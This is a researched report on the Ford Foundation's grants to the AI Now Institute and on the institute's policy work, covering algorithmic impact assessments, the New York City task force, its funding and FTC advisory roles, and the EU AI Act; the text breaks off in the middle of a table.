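# Ford Foundation grants to the AI Now Institute

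## What the Ford Foundation has given AI Now since 2017

The AI Now Institute is a research organisation in New York that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence and the power of the companies that build it. The Ford Foundation, one of the largest private foundations in the United States, approved its first grant for AI Now in October 2017. Ford's public grants database holds six records for the institute, totalling $1,612,500.

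Edsel Ford set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with a gift of $25,000. He and his father, the carmaker Henry Ford, both died in the 1940s and left it the equivalent of almost $4 billion. According to its *How we make grants*, the foundation takes no donations and is funded by the returns on its endowment, now $16 billion. US tax law requires private foundations to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. Ford's program officers mostly look for grantees themselves, and fewer than 1% of unsolicited applications succeed in a typical year. The foundation approved $773.4 million in grants in 2025, according to its *2025 Audited Financial Statements and Footnotes* (2026).

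Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded AI Now at New York University. It has been independent of the university since mid-2022. A charity named Aspiration handled its money at first, and the institute has since become a charity itself. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West direct it, and Whittaker is still its chief advisor. AI Now takes no money from corporate donors, including the technology companies it studies, and lists only foundations as its current funders.

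### How the grants work

Core support, which Ford also calls general support, is grant money that an organisation may spend on its work as a whole, whether on salaries, rent or a new line of research. Project support pays for one defined piece of work, usually with a deadline and set goals. Since January 2023, Ford has added at least 25% to eligible project grants for indirect costs such as accounting and heating. It exempts core support from this rule, presumably because recipients can already spend that money on such costs. Devex, a news outlet on international development, reported that Ford gives most of its AI grantees general operating support over several years.

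A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and administers grants for a project without charity status of its own. Aspiration did this for AI Now, so Ford's database lists Aspiration as the grantee for those years. It lists New York University as the grantee for the earlier grants. A search for only "AI Now Institute Inc" therefore returns one record and misses more than three quarters of the money.

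Ford has increased an AI Now grant once, by $275,000 in February 2024. It shows the added money under the same record as the original grant.

Ford pays for research that AI Now hopes will change policy. "Influence" is too loose a word for judging whether it does, so this section distinguishes access, uptake and effect. Access means officials hear an organisation, for instance at a hearing or in an advisory post. Uptake means they use its proposals, so that its wording or ideas appear in a bill, a rule or an agency's guidance. Effect means the outcome differs from what would have happened without the organisation. Access is easy to document, but effect is very hard to document because the alternative outcome can't be observed and other groups have usually pressed for the same thing.

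Ford's own publicity illustrates the difficulty of measuring the institute's influence. In a Ford feature on grantees, Myers West cited a 2023 AI Now report on computing power, which identified six regulatory agencies around the world that were opening investigations into concentration in AI infrastructure or had recently finished them. She reasonably took this as a sign of growing regulatory interest, but the report could not have prompted investigations that it counted as already existing, so the count does not measure AI Now's influence.

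Core support is even harder to trace to a result. If a grant pays a tenth of everyone's salary, no particular testimony or report can be attributed to it.

### The six records

Each yearly rate below is the grant amount divided by the number of months in the term, counting the first and last months in full, and multiplied by twelve. This assumes even spending over the term, which is a simplification.

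| Recipient | Approved | Term | Amount | Yearly rate | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | October 2017 | January 2018 to August 2020 | $250,000 | about $94,000 | A civil rights post at AI Now, to guide research on AI and civil rights |
| New York University | August 2019 | September 2019 to August 2021 | $250,000 | $125,000 | Core support for the Policy Research Program, on AI's impact on rights and liberties |
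| Aspiration | April 2022 | March 2022 to February 2023 | $170,000 | $170,000 | Core support for research on the ethical use and regulation of AI |
| Aspiration | March 2023, with an increase in February 2024 | February 2023 to March 2025 | $575,000 ($300,000 plus $275,000) | about $265,000 | Core support for research on the harms of concentrated power in the tech industry, and for policy recommendations |
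| Aspiration | February 2025 | February 2025 to January 2027 | $0 | $0 | Same wording as the March 2023 grant |
| AI Now Institute Inc | November 2025 | November 2025 to October 2026 | $367,500 | $367,500 | General support for research on the harms of concentrated power in the tech industry |

New York University received $500,000 of the total, Aspiration $745,000 and AI Now's own charity $367,500.

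Ford's latest grant gives AI Now $367,500 a year, about two thirds more than Ford's peak support during the university years. That peak was about $219,000 a year, from September 2019 to August 2020, when the terms of the two university grants overlapped. The 2022 grant, at $170,000, was below the peak but above the $125,000 a year that AI Now had been getting just before. Comparing individual grants overstates the growth because it ignores the overlap and shows support almost quadrupling from about $94,000 a year.

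The overlap may be partly due to an extended end date. Thirty-two months is an odd length for a grant that pays for a single post, and foundations often extend a grant without adding money when a project starts late or spends slowly. If Ford did so here, the original term was shorter and the true yearly rate was higher. The database gives only one end date for each grant, so it is unclear whether this happened.

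Similar caution applies to the $575,000. Ford approved $300,000 in March 2023 for a grant that had begun the month before, and added $275,000 about a year later. Each sum most likely covered about a year. If so, Ford's support was close to $300,000 a year from early 2023, dipped slightly in 2024 and rose to $367,500 in late 2025.

No Ford grant covers the six months from September 2021 to February 2022, around the time AI Now was leaving the university. From April to October 2025, the only grant in force was the $0 grant, so AI Now may have gone seven months without new money from Ford. The total averages about $183,000 a year from January 2018 to October 2026.

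These grants are ordinary in size for Ford. The Ford Foundation's *Awarded grants* gives a median of $250,000 for the 1,797 grants it made in 2022, and AI Now's grant that year was well below that. The $367,500 grant of November 2025 was about one dollar in every 2,100 that the foundation approved that year. Ford's share of AI Now's income is unknown. For most of the period, AI Now's accounts were included in those of the university or of Aspiration, and Holdings' *Ai Now Institute Inc*, a directory entry on the new charity, has no annual tax return for it yet.

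### From a civil rights post to concentrated power

In 2017 the Ford Foundation paid for one job, a "Civil Rights Program Associate", who was to guide research on how AI affects the civil rights of the general population and of marginalized groups. The grant was effectively project support, though not labeled as such. In 2019 Ford moved to core support, but only for AI Now's Policy Research Program, to study AI's impact on "rights and liberties". Ford filed that grant under both technology and civil and human rights.

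In 2022, the Ford Foundation funded research on "the ethical use and regulation of artificial intelligence technologies" and replaced the grant's civil rights label with one for "fair economies". The 2023 grant supported research on "the harms of unaccountable and concentrated power within the tech industry", together with "actionable, scalable policy recommendations". By November 2025, technology was the only topic label left. That month's grant description keeps the phrase about concentrated power but drops the one about recommendations. Ford gives no reason for the cut, and little can be inferred from it, since general support leaves AI Now free to keep making recommendations.

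The change is substantive. Civil rights research covers how automated systems affect the people they evaluate, such as whether a hiring tool turns down qualified applicants from one group more often than from another. Research on concentrated power covers who owns the data, the computing capacity and the markets. A company whose systems treat people fairly can still hold too much of that power. The remedies also differ, since audits and anti-discrimination law address biased systems, while competition law addresses dominant firms.

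It is less clear whether Ford steered AI Now towards the new subject or followed it there. AI Now says that funders do not dictate its areas of research or influence its findings, and that its funding is generally not tied to specific projects. That fits Ford's grants from 2019 onwards, but not the 2017 grant for a single post. Ford says its program staff seek out promising organisations and then work with them on the proposal, so they probably write the stated purpose of a grant together. The wording of the 2023 grant nearly matches AI Now's description of its own mission, in which the institute complains of "consolidation of power in very few companies" and "a lack of public accountability". This suggests that Ford adopted AI Now's framing, though a shared interest in the subject may also have helped make the 2023 grant so much larger than the one before.

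### The $0 record

In February 2025 the Ford Foundation approved a two-year grant of $0 to Aspiration for AI Now. It otherwise looks like a routine renewal. Its stated purpose is word for word the same as that of the 2023 grant, and its term began just as that grant was running out.

AI Now's change of legal form probably explains this. According to Holdings, which republishes data from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), AI Now Institute Inc obtained its ruling as a tax-exempt charity in June 2025, four months after Ford approved the grant. Until then Aspiration was the obvious recipient. SPARC (2025), a coalition of research libraries that was setting up its own charity that spring, explained that some funders insisted on having an organisation with current tax-exempt status hold their grants until the IRS had ruled. In October 2025 AI Now still described itself as "fiscally sponsored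 by Aspiration". In November Ford approved $367,500 for AI Now Institute Inc directly.

So Ford may well have approved a normal two-year grant through Aspiration, withdrawn it once AI Now could receive money itself, and made a new grant in its place. The Ford Foundation's *Grants database FAQs* support this, explaining that a grant appears in the database only after its first payment. Since the Aspiration grant is listed, this rule, taken literally, suggests that money went to Aspiration and came back.

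This is an inference, and some of the evidence doesn't fit it well. The direct grant runs for one year instead of two, and it ends three months before the $0 grant would have. The database lists the February 2025 approval itself as $0 and has no line for a reduction, though it lists increases separately. Ford could also have entered the grant as a placeholder while AI Now's charity application was pending, or cancelled it for an unrelated reason and found new money in the autumn. The amount Ford first had in mind, if there was one, is not public.

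Ford's tax return could settle much of this. Private foundations file a yearly return, Form 990-PF, that lists the grants they paid during the year and those they approved for later payment, so it would show any 2025 payment to Aspiration for AI Now. But the newest return on the Ford Foundation's list of filings covers 2024, and the $0 approval is from 2025.

### Why the total is a minimum

Ford describes its database as a list of active grants, which stay active until the grantee has met all its reporting requirements, so an older grant to AI Now could have dropped off. But Ford does not seem to remove old entries quickly, since the 2017 grant is still listed more than six years after its term ended. The list is unlikely to be missing a large grant, though a missing small grant is more plausible.

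The total also leaves out money that Ford gives jointly with others. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for AI Now from a fund that Ford and nine other foundations set up. Some of that may be Ford's money, but the announcement does not give each foundation's share.

The latest grant ended in October 2026, and as of early December the database shows no renewal. That is weak evidence that Ford has stopped funding AI Now, because a new grant doesn't appear in the database until the first payment. Ford also approved both the 2022 and the 2023 grants in the month after their terms began. If it followed the same pattern, it would approve a renewal starting in November 2026 only in December.

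## AI Now at New York University, 2016 to 2021

AI Now began on July 7, 2016, as a symposium on the social effects of artificial intelligence. Its founders were Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who had founded a research group at Google. A second symposium followed in July 2017 at the MIT Media Lab, and that year the project became an institute at New York University.

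The MacArthur Foundation also supported AI Now from the start. Its list of grants to the university, *New York University*, shows $25,000 for the first symposium, $10,000 for the second and then $1.5 million in general support for the institute. The description of the last grant lists four research areas: bias and inclusion, labor, rights and liberties, and critical infrastructure and safety. The first three had been themes of the 2017 symposium. MacArthur expected much of the work to happen through partnerships "across industry, academia, civil society and affected communities", so the institute's partners at this stage included companies.

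### Who else paid

| Funder | Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur | 2016 | $25,000 | First symposium |
| MacArthur | 2017 | $10,000 | Second symposium |
| MacArthur | 2017 | $1,500,000 | General support for four years and three months |
| Luminate | 2017 | $1,500,000 (unconfirmed) | Not stated |
| Ford | 2017 and 2019 | $500,000 | Civil rights post, then the Policy Research Program |
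| MacArthur | 2018 | $15,000 | Workshop on litigating algorithms |
| MacArthur | 2019 | $40,000 | Two more workshops on litigating algorithms |
| Sloan | 2019 | $1,999,053 | Research on AI training data |

The Sloan grant is the largest, but it paid for one project. The Sloan Foundation's *New York University* describes three years of work by Whittaker, Crawford and Jason Schultz, a law professor at the university, on where the best-known AI datasets came from and how people have used them. Schultz is the named investigator, so the money may never have been part of the institute's budget.

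Luminate is a philanthropic organisation founded by the Omidyar Group, which belongs to the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The $1.5 million figure comes from the Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, and Luminate has not confirmed it. The directory lists the grant twice, with the same amount and date (January 1, 2017). The second entry is most likely a duplicate, so the table includes the grant only once.

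Ford's $500,000 is about 9% of the $5.6 million in the table. Without the Luminate and Sloan grants, Ford's share rises to about 24%. Its true share is probably closer to 9%, because the table omits several funders whose contributions are unknown. One is the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Etulain, Barry and Horváth, who evaluated the initiative for its funders, cite AI Now's grantee reports. The initiative made 29 grants through its own networks, averaging about $280,000, and AI Now's was presumably one of them. Microsoft and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also gave money.

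MacArthur was the main confirmed funder. It gave about $353,000 a year in general support, well above Ford's peak of about $219,000, and unlike Ford's grants, this support was not limited to work on civil rights and policy.

### The civil rights post

The Ford Foundation does not name the person who filled the post it funded from January 2018. The most likely candidate is Rashida Richardson, a lawyer who became AI Now's director of policy research. The dates fit, as *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), a report she edited for AI Now, records her speaking for the New York Civil Liberties Union at a hearing in October 2017. By April 2018 she had helped draft AI Now's first major policy proposal.

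The title fits less well, because Ford paid for a "program associate", which sounds more junior than a director. Richardson's later title is a better match for Ford's 2019 grant to the Policy Research Program. Someone else may have held the program associate post, and no particular publication can safely be credited to it. Ford's connection to AI Now's policy work as a whole is much clearer, and most of that work in these years concerned governments' use of algorithms.

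### How an algorithmic impact assessment works

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), by Reisman, Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker, proposed a procedure for public agencies that use automated decision systems. These systems make or inform official decisions, for instance by scoring a defendant's risk of reoffending or assigning children to schools. The paper modeled the procedure on the environmental impact statement, which US federal agencies must prepare before taking actions that could damage the environment.

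An agency would go through the following steps, the first four of them before it finally decides to use a system:

1. It publishes its own definition of an automated decision system.
2. It discloses each system it has or plans to have, with the purpose, reach, internal rules for use and timetable.
3. It assesses each system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to affected communities, and explains how it will deal with the problems.
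4. It publishes a plan for giving outside researchers access once the system is running.
5. It takes comments from the public on all of this.
6. If it ignores serious objections, people can take them to an oversight body or a court, which could stop it from using the system.
7. It repeats the assessment on a regular schedule, for example every two years.

The procedure applies however the agency gets the system, which matters because some systems never go through normal purchasing. For example, the data company Palantir gave its software to the New Orleans police for free, so the city council had less reason to notice it.

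Outside review is the most demanding part. Reisman and colleagues wanted researchers and auditors to have ongoing access to a system, starting soon after its launch, for example within six months. Researchers would often need only the system's inputs and outputs and some basic information about the algorithm, though agencies would in many cases have to supply training data or records of past decisions. The agency would keep a public log of who had access and why. Affected communities could suggest researchers they trusted, and the researchers would publish their findings.

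Reisman and colleagues argued that a right to an explanation of one's own case is not enough, because discrimination often shows only across a group. They gave the example of New York police stopping and searching people on the street. An explanation of a single stop would not have revealed that more than 80% of those stopped were Black or Latino men.

They also recognized that a broad definition could force an agency to assess a spell-checker, while a narrow one could leave out school placement. They recommended that agencies require companies, which might invoke trade secrets, to waive such claims over testing and bias before signing a contract. To keep outside auditing from becoming unpaid work for researchers and communities, they proposed public funding, perhaps for an independent oversight office.

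The proposal's main weakness is that the agency assesses itself. The agency has usually already decided it wants the system, and the proposal sets no level of error or disparity that would require dropping it. The process therefore depends on outsiders with the time and skill to object. Reisman and colleagues acknowledged that without oversight the assessment could become a formality, which is why they included the right to challenge it. An agency could adopt only the first three steps and say that it did impact assessments while giving up very little.

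### The New York City task force

In August 2017 James Vacca, a member of the New York City Council, introduced a bill that would have made city agencies publish the source code of their algorithms. City officials objected that this was impractical and a security risk. In December the council replaced the requirement with a task force that would make recommendations, and the bill became law in January 2018. AI Now's proposal appeared three months later, so it can't have shaped the law.

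A coalition of advocates and researchers recommended task force members to Mayor Bill de Blasio, and in May 2018 he appointed several of them, including AI Now's Whittaker. In August the coalition sent the task force detailed recommendations and the names of more than 127 experts and organisations to consult. Richardson reports that the chairs thanked the coalition but never followed up.

The task force spent much of its time on the definition of an automated decision system. The city refused to give the task force a list of the systems that agencies were using, and at a council hearing in April 2019 the chairs admitted that the task force had not examined any. A week later, AI Now published its own chart of known systems, drawn from news reports and public documents. In written comments after a public forum in May, the AI Now Institute (2019) complained that vendors blocked scrutiny with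 broad claims of confidentiality, often without evidence that an audit would hurt them commercially.

The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) published its report in November without agreeing on a better definition of these systems than the law's, which was so broad that it arguably covered spreadsheets and internet searches. This was the spell-checker problem that AI Now had described the year before. The coalition's own definition would not have solved it, because it covered any software or process that aims to "automate, aid, or replace human decision-making". The coalition relied instead on a public list of the systems that agencies had decided to exclude, which people could challenge.

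The two sets of recommendations differ mainly in how much they oblige agencies to do.

| | AI Now's proposal, 2018 | Task force, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems | All that meet the agency's published definition | Highest-priority systems first, under guidelines still to be written |
| Public information | Required before the agency commits itself | Published where the law permits, after legal and security review |
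| Outside researchers | Continuing access | Agencies may bring in experts |
| Public comment | Required | Where legal and "operationally feasible" |
| Objections | Oversight body or court, which can stop the system | Existing appeals and a new online portal for questions |

The closest match is the task force's call for an internal process to check systems for disproportionate impact on protected groups. This is at most weak uptake, because the law already required the task force to recommend a procedure for this, and the task force collected more than 400 recommendations from many sources. It thanked AI Now for its comments, but the term "algorithmic impact assessment" does not appear in its recommendations.

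De Blasio released the report together with an order creating an algorithms management and policy officer. Richardson told Nextgov that the new post was an effort by the mayor and the city "to seem like they did something". Human Rights Watch (2019) pointed out that police investigative tools were exempt from the new oversight. One was Patternizr, which the department had built to look for patterns in crimes.

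AI Now published *Confronting Black Boxes* on December 4, about two weeks after the official report. It repeats the demand for impact assessments before an agency acquires a system and cites the 2018 proposal. It goes further by proposing that people injured by an agency's use of a system be able to sue, and that an agency have to stop using a system that harmed a protected group if a workable manual process existed. Richardson also argued that the city should use its purchasing power as leverage over vendors, according to Nonprofit Quarterly.

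*Confronting Black Boxes* gives a detailed but partisan history of the task force. Richardson was active in the coalition whose treatment it describes, and Whittaker was a member of the task force. The contributors wrote it before they could review the official findings. It conflicts with the task force's account most sharply over public involvement. The task force described a "robust public engagement plan" with two public forums and six community sessions. Richardson reports that the task force never announced the summer community meetings on its website, and that the chairs ended the first forum half an hour early when people began asking about the lack of public education. Both accounts could be accurate, since the meetings could have taken place without many people knowing about them.

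The coalition's strongest claim to influence concerns the task force's process. It probably helped bring about the forums, though they might well have happened without it. On March 1, 2019, it complained to the task force about the lack of public involvement, and within four weeks the task force announced the forums. But council members had raised the same concern in February, and the city comptroller also wrote to the chairs in March.

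### Influence beyond the task force

Two bills followed the New York episode. In June 2019 the state senator Andrew Gounardes proposed a statewide task force on AI in government, and the coalition advised him on how to avoid the city's mistakes. This shows that the coalition had access to him, but not whether he used its advice. In November the council member Peter Koo proposed that the city report every year on the automated decision systems its agencies use. AI Now wanted such reporting, but the idea was already before the council in 2017, when one draft of Vacca's bill would have required a public list, so Koo may not have taken it from AI Now.

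AI Now discussed impact assessments with the Dutch government, according to Etulain and colleagues. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, requires federal departments to complete an "algorithmic impact assessment" before they launch a system. The shared name and the timing make it plausible that Canada borrowed something from AI Now, but they don't prove it, because governments had long used impact assessments for privacy and the environment.

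Whittaker testified to the House Science Committee in June 2019 on the social and ethical implications of AI, and to the House Oversight Committee in January 2020 on facial recognition. Both hearings count as access. Etulain and colleagues also credit AI Now with contributing to a Congressional Black Caucus briefing on AI, but their footnote cites a report by Access Now, a digital rights group, so they may have confused the two organizations.

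AI Now also tried to influence policy through the courts. In 2018 AI Now, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights organisation) and the university's Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law held a workshop on challenging government algorithms. MacArthur's 2019 grant was for two more workshops, one in the United States and one in the European Union. These were meant to let people with experience of such lawsuits, in fields including employment, social benefits and criminal justice, compare strategies.

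Access, uptake and effect are poor measures of this work, because most participants were not officials and any result would come through later cases. Etulain and colleagues credit EFF with two court rulings against the use of AI to implicate or imprison people, but they don't connect either ruling to the workshops.

### The dispute over corporate money

In December 2019 The Intercept published *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, a broad attack on the field by Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab. Ochigame distinguished between no legal regulation of a technology, moderate regulation that requires technical adjustments, and restrictive regulation that limits or bans its use. Ochigame argued that technology companies accept the first two and oppose the third, and that they fund academic work on "ethical AI" because it keeps attention on voluntary principles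 and technical fixes for bias.

The main evidence came from the Partnership on AI, a group founded by large technology companies. In 2018 it drafted a statement on a California law that expanded the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues opposed such algorithms altogether, while the partnership set out requirements for using them responsibly. Joichi Ito, the director of the Media Lab, complained privately that the partnership would "water down" objections.

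Ochigame mentions AI Now in one sentence of the article, in a list of institutes with industry ties, and notes that a Microsoft researcher co-founded it and that Microsoft, Google and DeepMind partly funded it. The institute has itself listed Microsoft Research and DeepMind among its past funders, so the basic charge is correct. The amounts are not public. The article contains no reply from AI Now, and the institute does not seem to have responded publicly elsewhere. It later stopped taking corporate money, though there is no evidence that Ochigame prompted this.

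AI Now also had links to technology money beyond the companies that Ochigame named. Luminate and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a member of Microsoft's board, each gave $10 million of the $26 million raised for the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. Omidyar's money supported both sides of the dispute, through Luminate and through The Intercept, which he also funded.

The case that any of this money compromised AI Now's research is weak. Ochigame identifies no finding that AI Now changed or suppressed, and concedes that some research in the field is "useful and nuanced". AI Now's main proposal also went well beyond technical fixes. It would have made vendors give up some of their secrecy and let the public go to court to stop a system. Companies selling to governments would probably not welcome either change.

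A subtler version of the objection, that funders can influence which subjects researchers choose without changing their conclusions, is harder to dismiss. The 2018 proposal covered only public agencies. It would have bound Google or Microsoft when they sold a decision system to a city, but not when they used algorithms on their own customers. Reisman and colleagues noted that European law already required assessments from private companies as well as public bodies, so a wider proposal was conceivable. The narrower scope could also have an innocent explanation, since agencies hold legal power over people, owe them due process and are easier for a city council to regulate. The record of these years doesn't show which explanation is right.

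## Independence and the turn to corporate power, 2021 to early 2025

On November 19, 2021, Lina Khan, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), appointed Meredith Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now as advisers on artificial intelligence. The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law against private companies, whereas AI Now's 2018 proposal on impact assessments had covered only public agencies.

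AI Now left New York University in mid-2022, while Kak and Myers West were advising the FTC. They recall in *2023 Landscape* (2023) that ChatGPT came out in their last month there, so they left around the end of 2022. Ford's 2022 grant of $170,000 therefore paid for a year in which AI Now's future directors spent about nine months advising the government.

After the move, AI Now remained a project of Aspiration, not a legally separate organisation, until 2025. Ford's grant records for these years also name a "Cadence Project Committee", presumably the group that oversaw the project at Aspiration.

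Kak became executive director and Myers West managing director, and they now share the title of co-executive director. InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research group, dates Kak's appointment to September 2022 in its AI Now Institute entry, so she may have held both jobs for a few months. Whittaker became president of the messaging app Signal that September and remained AI Now's chief advisor. Kate Crawford, the other founder, was no longer active in the institute by June 2024. AI Now kept a connection to academia through Kak, who also held a research post at Northeastern University.

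### What the funding policy rules out

AI Now accepts no donations from any company, a rule that would have excluded the money Microsoft and DeepMind gave while the institute was based at a university. The institute says it "currently" follows this rule, so the rule could change.

The rule does not bar technology money that comes through a foundation. Omidyar Network and Luminate both spend Pierre Omidyar's money. The Mozilla Foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser, and most of that company's revenue comes from Google, which pays to be the browser's default search engine. Neither link seems to have made AI Now gentler with Google. Kak and Myers West accuse Google of using Privacy Sandbox, its project to replace advertising cookies, to strengthen its own data collection while "hollowing out its competitors".

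InfluenceWatch lists five funders as of June 2024: Ford, the Open Society Foundations, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Luminate. It lists MacArthur, the main confirmed funder of the university years, only as a past supporter. Omidyar Network records $100,000 for "AI Now, a project of Aspiration" in June 2023. It also gave Aspiration $150,000 that November without naming a project. Aspiration was sponsoring other groups too, so that money may not have been for AI Now. Ford's two grants in this period totaled $745,000. It is unclear how much Open Society, Mozilla and Luminate gave.

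Omidyar Network and Luminate make separate grants, but they share a founder and money still passes between them. Counting them as two independent sources of support for AI Now would overstate how varied its funding was. Pierre Omidyar set up Omidyar Network in 2004, and Government Technology's *New Global Civic Tech Group Emerges from Omidyar Network* calls it an "impact investment" firm. According to Luminate's *Who we are*, he and Pam Omidyar established Luminate in 2018 with a team that had worked on governance inside Omidyar Network for over a decade. The largest item on Omidyar Network's list is $7.5 million in March 2023 for Reset, a Luminate project.

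The policy's larger weakness is that a funder doesn't need to dictate findings if it can choose whom to pay. Foundations in this field also coordinate. In November 2023, ten of them, including Ford, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Open Society, promised to align their AI grants. MacArthur Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* put their combined contribution at more than $200 million. It is unclear how much of this was new, since Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* describes the $200 million as already invested in the field.

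Data & Society, another New York institute that studies the social effects of technology, lists Ford, Luminate, Open Society and Omidyar Network among its 2022 funders. If these foundations lost interest at the same time, AI Now and its closest peers would all lose money.

Omidyar Network's priorities for its share of the initiative were close to AI Now's. It put up $30 million and commissioned focus groups to help decide what to fund. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported that participants wanted immediate harms such as racial bias and deepfakes to take priority over existential risk. Kak and Myers West had complained about energy going into "far-off hypotheticals" in April, months before the focus groups met. AI Now therefore did not get its position from Omidyar, though holding it may have made AI Now easier to fund.

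### The 2023 report on tech power

Kak and Myers West published *2023 Landscape*, subtitled "Confronting tech power", on April 11, 2023. Their thesis is that "there is no AI without Big Tech", by which they mainly mean Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. They argue that these companies have advantages in data, computing power and geopolitical standing.

These advantages reinforce one another. A company with many users can use data on their behavior to train better products. It can use its profits to buy firms that hold more data, as well as the chips and data centers that large models need. Smaller developers then have to rent computing power from it, which is why Kak and Myers West call AI startups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". The owner of the infrastructure can also set terms. Kak and Myers West cite Microsoft's threat to restrict access to Bing search data for customers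 who were developing potential competitors to GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Microsoft had backed. A government that sees these companies as assets in a race with China also has a reason not to restrain them.

An audit of a single system might show that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, but it would not change the vendor's control over data and computing. Kak and Myers West add that audits leave outsiders to find the harm, and that companies already sell audits without agreed standards or methods. They also argue that companies support audits to head off stricter rules. They cite Washington state's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support and required audits and consultation instead of the ban on police use that many advocates wanted.

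They would put the burden of proof on companies, as with food and medicine, and ban some uses outright, including emotion recognition, particularly at work. They also want strict limits on collecting personal data (data minimization), arguing that having less data would reduce companies' power and make some systems impossible to build. They ask regulators to consider what data a merged company would hold before approving a deal, and Congress to pass a set of antitrust bills that had stalled.

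This reversed AI Now's order of priorities. Kak and Myers West write that impact assessments and "access to data" mandates, among other measures, were getting too much attention. Both were central to the institute's 2018 proposal, which Whittaker co-wrote, and she also contributed to the 2023 report. The two positions are still compatible, since Kak and Myers West would accept transparency measures alongside firm prohibitions.

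The case against relying on audits is persuasive, but requiring companies to prove their products harmless raises the same problem, because that proof needs a test of harm, and any such test will look a lot like an audit. If nobody agrees on how to audit an algorithm, regulators will also struggle to judge a company's proof. Bans avoid this problem, but only for uses that lawmakers are willing to give up altogether. Competition policy doesn't solve it, because small vendors can sell biased hiring tools as easily as a large one can.

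The Ford Foundation published a softer version of the argument in "Make It Count", a series in which grantees each offer a number to know for "ending inequality worldwide". In her feature, Myers West says that data and computing power are concentrated in very few companies, which gives them economic and political power, and asks whom the technology serves. The feature includes a call for more "regulatory friction" and campaigning, but omits the geopolitical advantage, the attack on audits, the bans and the antitrust bills. Ford thus presented corporate concentration as a cause of inequality, the foundation's central theme, alongside grantees working on feminist technology funding, fossil fuels and household finances. The words are Myers West's, so the feature doesn't show who chose the emphasis.

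### Advising the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC post gave AI Now's leaders closer access to officials than they had had before. The three advisers joined what the FTC called an "informal AI Strategy Group", which worked with the agency's chief technology officer. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) described the appointments as a likely sign of more attention to technologies such as facial recognition. The group had no power to make rules or bring cases, and its advice is not public. The report that Kak and Myers West published a few months after leaving the agency is the best guide to what they wanted.

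Three pieces of FTC work come close to it:

- In June 2022 the FTC warned Congress against relying on AI to detect harmful online content. Kak and Myers West cite this report in support of their own view. Congress had ordered it before they arrived.
- In August 2022 the FTC asked the public whether it should write rules on commercial surveillance, including limits on data collection and on discrimination by algorithms. Accountable Tech, an advocacy group, had petitioned for a ban on surveillance advertising the year before. The FTC never issued the rules.
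- In December 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department published new merger guidelines, which recognize that a platform can weaken rivals by buying data they need. This is close to what *2023 Landscape* asked for. But the agencies had begun the revision in January 2022, and Khan had given merger policy to another adviser, the economist John Kwoka.

Any of these could reflect the advisers' influence, but the public record does not establish that any of them does. Kak and Myers West's broader point, that existing law already covers AI, was FTC policy before they arrived at the agency. According to the National Law Review, the FTC warned in April 2021 guidance that using a biased algorithm to discriminate in lending is illegal.

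AI Now may have influenced Ford more than Ford influenced AI Now. Kak and Myers West write that their time in government "helped clarify the path for the work ahead". Khan, who led the FTC while they were there, had made her name as a critic of Amazon's market power, and they returned with a program built around competition. Ford's first grant for research on "concentrated power" began in February 2023, soon after their return, so it is more likely that Ford followed AI Now to the subject than that AI Now followed Ford. The interest predated their time at the FTC, though, since the agency's announcement of the appointments already described Whittaker and Myers West as researchers on the political economy of technology.

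InfluenceWatch repeats an accusation by the Daily Wire, a conservative news site, that groups funded by Omidyar used their influence to place staff in the Biden administration's regulatory agencies. The three did go to the FTC, and AI Now may already have received Omidyar money by then. The Civic Tech Field Guide dates an unconfirmed $1.5 million grant from Luminate to 2017, a year before Luminate existed. If that date is right, the money presumably came from Omidyar Network, where Luminate's team then worked. Omidyar Network's current list of grants includes one to AI Now, but it came after Kak and Myers West had left the FTC. None of this shows that a donor arranged the appointments, and Khan had an obvious reason to want people who knew the subject.

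Much of Khan's program did not outlast her tenure at the FTC, which ended in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan that July, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its earlier investigations and orders for undue burdens on AI. In December the agency cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. But Khan's successor, Andrew Ferguson, had decided in February to keep the merger guidelines.

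### General-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 imposed its main duties on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so its developer would have avoided most of these duties. A small company that built a hiring tool on someone else's model would have been legally responsible for it, even though the company could not inspect the model's training data.

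In late 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, proposed some duties for developers and left the details to the Commission. It also proposed exempting developers that ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had good reason to expect misuse.

In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (2023), Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues attacked this exemption and called for duties that start during development. They compared the disclaimer to online privacy notices, which few people read or understand. Myers West was a co-author, as were Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, an AI company. AI Now bans corporate money but evidently not work with companies. The Mozilla Foundation counted 57 further signatories when it announced the brief.

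The Act became law in 2024 and met the five demands unevenly.

| Demand in the brief | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Define general-purpose AI broadly, beyond chatbots and image generators | Mostly lost. The Act covers models of "significant generality", and the Commission's 2025 guidelines focus on large models that generate language, images or video |
| Treat risks such as bias as part of the model itself | Partly met. Only developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks |
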